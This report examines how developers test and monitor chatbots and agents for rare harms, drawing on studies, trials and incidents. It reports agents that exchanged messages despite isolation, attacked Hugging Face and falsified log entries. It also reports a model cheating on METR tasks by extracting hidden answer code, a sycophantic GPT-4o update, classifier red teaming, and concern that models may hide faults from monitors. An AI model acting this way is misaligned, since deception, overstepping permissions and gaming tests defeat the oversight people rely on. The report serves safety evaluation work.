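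Epping and colleagues tested whether known cases can also reduce misses. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, 290 participants judged cells for signs of cancer. A third of the images were known cases, and participants learned the right answer immediately after judging each one. They got no feedback on the other images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images. When half were, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

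Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, the majority verdict of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells, while the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer. Epping and colleagues then used the known cases to correct the probabilities, first for each person and afterwards for the group average:

ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(original odds) + β

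Here the odds are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer, and the researchers chose the α and β that made the probabilities best match the known answers. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A developer could similarly ask raters how likely a reply is to cause serious harm. But at a 3% false alarm rate, a sample of 30,000 replies would produce about 900 false alarms.

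Inserted items don't always help. Wolfe and others tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan.

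The benefit may also be limited to the kind of harm the developer inserts. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters. The more often a letter appeared in the known examples, the more those examples helped people find it. Inserting wrong doses might therefore do little to help raters notice a reply that encourages a delusion.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

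Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach a very low failure rate with the help of contractors (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model continued stories by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

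Contractors labelled the training examples and then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. The researchers retrained the classifier on these passages, on automatic paraphrases of them, and on more passages that contractors wrote with a tool suggesting which words to change. They also set the classifier to block anything slightly suspicious. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the first model could try again.

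To measure the result, contractors labelled 100,033 new story excerpts. At least two people judged each one, and a third settled disagreements. The contractors found 2,447 injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.26%. Even this many labels couldn't show whether the retraining had helped with ordinary stories, because the best and worst versions differed by only one miss. An injury that both the contractors and the classifier overlooked didn't count as a miss.

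Retraining made it harder to fool the classifier on purpose. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the final version, up from 13 for the original. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. Although the final classifier missed fewer than one injury in 1,000 on ordinary stories, one contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour.

### Why red teaming gives no failure rate

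The contractors who attacked the classifier were red teaming, or deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. Red teaming is often the fastest way to find a rare failure, and a single example proves that the failure can happen. But the number of failures found depends on how many people search, how skilled they are and what tools they have. Ziegler and colleagues reported that contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, while the researchers, who searched differently, found more blatant ones.

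A red team may find a failure that occurs only after a bizarre prompt no ordinary user will type, and miss one that follows from a parent's misspelled question about fever medicine. Finding no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in real use, because the rule of three requires a random sample of that use. The time needed to find a failure can show whether a new version is harder to break, if people of similar skill attack both versions.

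Once a red team has found a failure, the developer can collect similar requests from real conversations into a separate group and sample from that group to estimate how often the failure occurs. Before release, the developer has to use conversations from an older model or a small trial, and later check the estimate against real use.

### Forecasting from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A chatbot can answer the same message in many ways, so even a message it almost always refuses has some small chance of producing a harmful reply. They measure this chance for each test message and look at how the highest chances rise as the number of messages grows.

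They found that the growth follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the chance of harm for the riskiest message that one would expect among n messages, then approximately

−ln Q(n) = C / n^k

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test messages. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln Q has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula makes it fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

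| Number of messages | −ln Q | Chance of harm from the riskiest message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Raters who read one reply to each of the 1,000 test messages would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 messages to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings for this test, 72% were within that range, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Although a factor of ten is a wide margin, evaluators can't forecast the risk at all from a set of ratings in which no output was marked harmful.

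Most of these tests used a shortcut: the researchers chose one specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly from the model, without generating any replies. In a more realistic test, they generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 messages and had a program look for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest message would work more than half the time. A test of this size involves at least a million replies, so a developer would need an AI judge or another program to check them.

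The method also assumes that people will use the chatbot in the same way after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. They forecast for at most about a thousand times as many messages as they had tested. Going from 1,000 test messages to 900 million a week would mean forecasting for 900,000 times as many.

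## Whole conversations, agent runs and real outcomes

Reading more replies doesn't help if each one looks harmless on its own. Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how much fever medicine to give a child and gets the standard dose. Twenty messages earlier, the parent had mentioned giving the child a cold syrup that contains the same drug, so the standard dose is too much. A paediatrician who saw only that reply would approve it.

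To find such harms, a developer has to judge more than single replies. It can examine a whole conversation, a user's life over several weeks, everything an AI agent did during a task, or what people manage to do with a model's help. Each of these takes longer to examine than a single reply, so the developer can examine fewer of them.

### Why long conversations fail more often

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

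Long conversations would contain more failures even without this degradation, because each reply is another chance to fail. The table compares a chatbot whose failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000 replies with one whose rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 after the hundredth reply. It assumes that failures occur independently.

| Replies in the conversation | Chance of a failure at a constant rate | Chance of a failure if the rate rises |
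|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 18% | 67% |

A developer can distinguish these chatbots only by testing them for more than five replies and recording the reply at which each failure occurred.

A random sample of conversations will usually contain few long ones. Suppose one conversation in 100 has 200 replies and the others have four each. A sample of 1,000 conversations will include about ten long ones, although long conversations contain a third of all replies. Raters who judge single replies will therefore see plenty of text from long conversations, but without the earlier messages needed to understand it.

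Risk can also build up across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and make a related request in another. The second chat may look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the first. OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

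### Building and scoring a long test

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The company gave some results in May but did not explain who or what plays the user. A tester has at least three options:

- Write all the user's messages in advance. Every model then gets the same messages, but the user can't react and may carry on as if the chatbot had not just suggested calling a friend.
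- Have a second language model play the user from a written profile. This user can react, but may be calmer or more coherent than a real person in crisis.
- Take a recorded conversation and have the new model write only the next reply. This is cheap and realistic, but it can't show whether the new model would have let the conversation get that far.

A person or an AI judge then reads the conversation and scores it against a rubric. The rubric must account for earlier messages. In the fever medicine example, the chatbot should pass only if it warns the parent about the syrup. The tester can count the conversations that contain a failure, and record how early the first failure comes in each and whether the chatbot corrects itself afterwards.

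In its May 2026 tests, OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations. This is stricter than the measure in the October 2025 tests, where AI graders checked only that a reply contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallowed. A reply that overlooked a hint of suicide could pass the earlier tests.

A good test also needs harmless conversations that end with the same message as the risky ones, just as a set of check items for raters needs harmless items. For example, a model should give a straightforward answer to someone who asks how to write a will after ten messages about a new baby, but take more care if those messages were about despair.

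### What OpenAI's results show

The May 2026 announcement gives these improvements in safe responses:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the scores from before and after the update, but the percentages limit how high the earlier scores could have been. If safe responses to suicide and self-harm rose by half, the model gave them in at most 67% of the long conversations before the update, because one and a half times any higher figure would exceed 100%. If OpenAI means percentage points, the earlier score was at most 50%. It could have been above 67% only if OpenAI means that it halved the number of failures.

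Yet in October 2025 OpenAI had reported that an earlier model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Both claims can be true if the later test contained much harder cases. A reliability figure for long conversations therefore means little unless the developer also describes the conversations. These are all OpenAI's own tests, and none shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

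OpenAI also scored the safety summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 is possible even if about one summary in six got the lowest score. Such an error could matter a great deal to a user if it leads ChatGPT to wrongly treat them as suicidal.

Reading whole conversations is slow. A conversation with 100 replies of 200 words each, plus 100 short messages from the user, has about 23,000 words and takes more than an hour and a half to read. In that time, a rater could judge 32 single replies at three minutes each. Reading the whole conversation also tells the rater much more about the user's private life.

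Brief ratings remain useful for checking that a safeguard doesn't make ordinary chats worse. OpenAI compared everyday replies with and without safety summaries and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. A developer could also use brief ratings to measure how much context matters, by showing some raters only the last reply and others the earlier messages too, then comparing how many replies each group flags. If raters who see the earlier messages flag many more replies in chats about medicine, for example, then raters need to read those chats in full.

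### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Even a rater who reads an entire conversation can't see whether it left the user better or worse off a month later. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tried to measure this directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days.

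The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of chat mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of someone's life.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between the groups. For example, users of either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text. But the researchers had adjusted these results for the time people spent with ChatGPT, and the assigned group affected that time. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people across groups who spent the same amount of time therefore means comparing somewhat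 different kinds of people. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the difference. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonely and then turned to ChatGPT.

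The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, so the trial can't show much about people who talk to it for hours.

Scores for individual replies would have predicted the outcome poorly. An AI classifier judged 47% of the chatbot's messages empathetic in the text groups, 43% with the expressive voice and 29% with the neutral one. A rater might well have predicted from this that text users would benefit most, but they did worst in the first version of the results, and the groups did not differ significantly in the revised version.

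### Other trials that lasted weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) was much smaller than Fang and colleagues' trial but had the control group that theirs lacked. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an AI companion, or to play word games for three weeks. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

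The most useful evidence about ratings comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. The most eager version was warm and claimed to have feelings, and the least eager was cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

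After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the weeks people became sadder about parting from the model, especially the warmer versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

A contractor who compares two replies is in a similar position to a participant in the first session. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern, as participants rated the warmer versions no more helpful than the colder ones at any point in the month. A brief rating of helpfulness may therefore predict later opinion better than a brief rating of charm.

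*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a slightly longer randomised trial, lasting six weeks, that did find a benefit. Users of Flourish, a wellbeing app, had to log in only twice a week. They reported more positive feelings than the control group in weeks four and six, having started at about the same level. This suggests that some effects take weeks to appear, but an app that researchers designed to improve wellbeing is very different from a general chatbot.

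*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and links this to less contact with other people. This doesn't prove that the companionship causes the harm, because people who are already losing touch with their friends may be the ones who keep talking to an AI companion.

None of these trials is large enough to detect rare disasters. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000 each month, a trial with 981 participants would have about a 9% chance of seeing even one case in a month. Developers have to look for such cases in complaints, hospital reports and real conversations.

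The MIT and OpenAI trial involved about 2,400 hours of conversation. A large developer can afford to pay for that much time, but the results take at least a month. Brief ratings can help researchers learn more from such a trial. For example, raters could mark every reply that discourages a user from seeing friends, and the researchers could then test whether users who got more of these replies became more isolated. A developer could get better evidence of cause and effect by randomly assigning some users to a version that never gives such replies.

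### What an agent did

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or changing files. Suppose a company asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a folder that nobody has opened for a year, switches off the backups because they take up room, and deletes the folder. Each action might be sensible in some circumstances, but together they destroy the company's only copy of its old accounts. A rater who saw only the last action would not know that the backups were gone.

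Reviewing such a sequence can take far more work than reading a conversation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which tests AI models, examined what they did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

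Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process). The table gives a low estimate of how long one person would need to read everything at 240 words a minute. It assumes each transcript has only one million tokens and a token is three-quarters of a word.

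| Material | Amount | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, excluding files, at one minute each | about 63,000 | about 1,050 hours |
| Transcripts | about 1,300 | about 68,000 hours |

The transcripts alone would take one person 34 years of full-time work to read. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had 180 hours. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

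Checking the assistants' work also required expertise. The assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and passages from the transcripts were hard to understand without a lot of context. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers to help them understand the material. Even so, they at first thought a common term in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

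The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries that the investigators found were small and obvious, but a reviewer who assumes that a log shows what really happened could be wrong.

This was an exceptional incident, and most agent runs are much shorter. A reviewer with the right background might check a 50-action run in half an hour. But a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once still can't have people read every log.

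Some passages in the transcripts were alarming on their own. One agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" A contractor who knew the agents were supposed to be isolated could have recognised the problem in seconds, but the sentence was hard to find among millions of others. Once a program has picked out a passage, raters can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether the task's instructions allowed the action. They need to see those instructions and the actions just before the passage, and should be able to pass unclear cases to a specialist.

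### What people achieve with a model's help

A text that looks dangerous may not help anyone do harm. A detailed answer about growing viruses may alarm a rater but contain mistakes, repeat what is already on YouTube, or be too difficult for a beginner to follow. The only way to find out whether an answer helps is to test what people can do with it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do lab work. The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet and the leading language models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other half to use only the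 internet. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
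| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is far from significant. The last difference is significant, but people who attended regularly are a selected group, and this was one of several comparisons. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

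The trial therefore doesn't show that the models gave no help. The interval for the core sequence runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the next task. People with language models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A generalist rater would probably find the useful and wrong answers equally technical and equally worrying.

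Models seem to help novices much more with tasks on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between the computer and laboratory results suggests that written tests can exaggerate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. But the studies used different people and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the laboratory.

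The laboratory results are weak evidence about today's models. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, became available to participants only about two weeks before it ended. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder because it would also involve obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

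Such trials take a lot of time. The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, enough for 450,000 three-minute ratings. A developer can't run a trial like this for every new model, and by the time the results appear, the model tested may be out of date.

Specialists' ratings can help decide which trials are worth the expense. If biologists find that a model's instructions for a task contain mistakes that would make it fail, a laboratory trial of that task can be postponed. Hong and colleagues also recorded what participants asked the models, so specialists could score the answers and researchers could check whether participants who got higher-scoring answers were more successful. If they weren't, a developer would have reason to doubt that the scores measure danger.

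A trial can be much cheaper for everyday harms. A developer could give 100 parents a bottle of coloured water and a syringe, let them ask the chatbot about a child with a fever, and measure how much they draw up. This would catch wrong doses in the replies as well as correct doses that parents misunderstand. Raters who see only the text can't detect those misunderstandings.

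## Length of testing and the decision to release

After choosing its tests, a developer has to decide how long to run them and which results would stop a release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and some of its experts had felt that something was wrong.

### What more time buys

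Developers can speed up some kinds of testing by adding raters. If each rater reads 100 replies a day, ten raters need 30 days to read 30,000 replies, and a hundred raters need three days. A developer that only wants a bigger sample can therefore add raters instead of delaying the release.

The steps in a repair, by contrast, have to happen in order. Testers find a fault, engineers fix it, and testers check that the fix worked and broke nothing else. Suppose a model has ten serious faults, and each round of testing and repair takes five working days and removes 60% of the remaining faults that the tests can detect.

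| Working days | Rounds | Faults left if the tests can detect all ten | Faults left if the tests can detect only seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The first few rounds of testing help a great deal. But if no test checks for three of the faults, extending testing from 20 days to 40 achieves almost nothing, and the developer would do better to spend a few of those days writing a new test.

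People who attack a model also benefit from time, since they learn from failed attempts. Testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangers, according to *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble* on The Digital Speaker, a personal site that relays press reports. This is weak evidence, and a larger team might have found the dangers sooner.

Some effects, such as emotional dependence, take weeks to develop, and nobody can speed them up. A trial with ten times as many participants gives more precise estimates, but if it has to follow each person for four weeks, it still takes four weeks.

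### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the release of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

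Before the launch, OpenAI had these results:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also questions about suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Impressions of experts inside OpenAI | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
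| A/B test | Reactions of a small group of users to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The experts did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of what it called the experts' "subjective flags", and it chose to launch it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

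Users had meanwhile posted screenshots of alarming replies. *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) describes one in which ChatGPT applauded a text full of schizophrenic delusions, and others in which it allegedly supported plans for terrorism. People choose the worst examples to post, so the screenshots don't show how common such replies were or how many users came to harm.

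### Would a longer test have caught it?

A longer A/B test might have made things worse, because it would have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the new version without providing any more information about whether it flattered them. Suppose 1,000 people rate each version, and the thumbs-up share rises from 70% to 73%. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 3 ± 4 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. If the test ran long enough to include 100,000 people per version, the interval would shrink to about 3 ± 0.4 points.

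A direct test of sycophancy could have been quick. A tester can ask a model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who firmly believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to the user's answer. With a few hundred questions and automatic checking, this should take hours rather than weeks.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the failure to missing measurements of this kind, saying that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had expanded its tests. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, and who calls the question understudied. If Schulman is right, contract raters have an advantage when they read somebody else's conversation. They aren't the ones receiving the compliments, so they may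 notice them sooner, especially if the rubric counts sycophancy as a fault.

The length of testing did matter partly. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking the same users again after several weeks might have shown whether the flattery lost its appeal, as warmth did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Even a few extra days would have given the experts a chance to work out what was bothering them.

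### How much weight an uneasy expert deserves

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the hands-on checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals, most of them good, and points out that strange models are common and it is hard to say what is wrong with them.

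A vague warning is often a false alarm, but this doesn't make it worthless. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and experts feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious flaw is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

If a company cancelled every update its experts disliked, it would lose about five good updates for each bad one it stopped. But a 17% chance of a serious flaw is far too high for a release to 500 million people. Good A/B test results would lower that chance only if users dislike the flaw, and many people like flattery.

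OpenAI described the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. It could also have delayed the launch for a week, asked the experts for examples and turned them into a test. If the test had shown no problem, OpenAI would have lost only a week.

### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it would:

- treat behaviour such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even if nobody can measure it precisely and A/B tests look good
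- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI's later publications allow only a partial check. In May 2025, work on emotional reliance was still separate from the release process. By October, OpenAI was comparing versions of GPT-5 on emotional reliance. This is progress, but a company can measure a behaviour without letting the results block a launch. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces the general release of a newer family of models, contains dozens of scores for subjects such as coding and science but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may report such results elsewhere,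 for example in the model's system card, a separate document about safety tests.

Outsiders will find the first promise the hardest to verify, because they may never hear about a launch that OpenAI blocked. The company could help by publishing which behaviour tests it ran before each release, what results would have stopped the release, and how it responded to any warnings from its experts.

### From six months to a few days

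About two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. GPT-4 had undergone six months of tests, but testers had only days for the reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says the Financial Times spoke to eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

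METR similarly said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple software to turn the model into an agent, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. A rushed test can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks. Automation is a fair answer on the number of tests but a weaker one on repeated repairs, and it can't speed up effects that take weeks to appear.

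Critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then continued training. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Yet the changes in the GPT-4o update each looked harmless alone. A developer that changes a model after testing should at least repeat the most important tests on the version it intends to release.

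### Twenty business days

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a guideline on testing time. Signatories agree to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most of the risks and methods it covers.

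This is an example, not a fixed minimum. It also applies only to the most advanced models and to what the Code calls systemic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A single wrong dose of fever medicine would not normally count as a systemic risk. A company can also skip much of the process for a model it has good reason to consider about as safe as an earlier one. It might well have thought this of an update that mainly changed a chatbot's personality.

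Twenty business days are enough for four rounds in the earlier example, but not for a four-week trial with users, because the researchers would have no time left to prepare the trial or analyse the data.

Companies don't always publish how long they tested. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but it measured the automated attacks on the model in computing time, equivalent to about 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. A thousand such chips would need 29 days, and ten thousand would need less than three. The figure is therefore a good guide to the number of attacks but a poor one to how long people had to study the results.

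METR (2026) evaluated the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and listed the access it received but not how many days it had. It tried to estimate the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. Running the same tasks for another week would not have settled which was right. Evaluators would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, which also take time to design.

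### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and lets more people use it only if nothing serious goes wrong. The model might go to staff, then volunteers, then 1% of ordinary users, and finally everyone. Before each stage, the developer should write down how long it will last, what the team will measure and what result will end it.

The main benefit is that fewer people are exposed while the developer reacts. In the earlier example, users ask 900 million questions a week and one reply in a million is seriously harmful. Suppose users report a tenth of these cases, and the developer's rule is to withdraw the model after the second confirmed report, which takes four days.

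| | Released to 1% of users | Released to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures per week | 9 | 900 |
| Average wait for the second report | 2.2 weeks | under 4 hours |
| Failures by then | about 20 | about 20 |
| Failures while the developer withdraws the model | 5 | 514 |

The small release leads to about 25 failures instead of more than 530, but those failures are still harmful replies that people receive so that the developer can learn about the fault. Volunteers in an alpha test at least know that they are trying something unfinished, whereas people whom a developer picks for an A/B test may not. Users bear this part of the risk even if the developer does everything right, because no affordable test before release can rule out such a rare fault.

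A first stage can also be too small or too different from ordinary use. With 1,000 users, the developer in this example would probably see no failure for years. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It made the model generally available thirteen days later. Trusted partners may be good at finding security problems, but they probably ask few questions about children's fevers.

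The general rollout was due to take only about 24 hours, which is long enough to notice a technical breakdown but not growing dependence among users. A stage of any length is also useless if the developer watches the wrong measure. The GPT-4o update, for example, passed its A/B test, which was itself a small first stage.

Developers can withdraw a model only if they control it. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o because the model ran on the company's own computers. Nobody can reliably take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a developer that plans to release a model for download should offer it through its own service first.

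### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, a developer can collect complaints, reward people who report faults, search logs for warning signs and have raters review samples of real conversations. It needs several of these methods because users don't complain about everything that harms them. If ChatGPT confidently gives a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine, the parent may press thumbs-up and never connect the child's illness with the reply.

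Staff often use a model before its public release, so monitoring can start during internal use. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, and that the company had shared the incidents. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have become better at hiding them. It said evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

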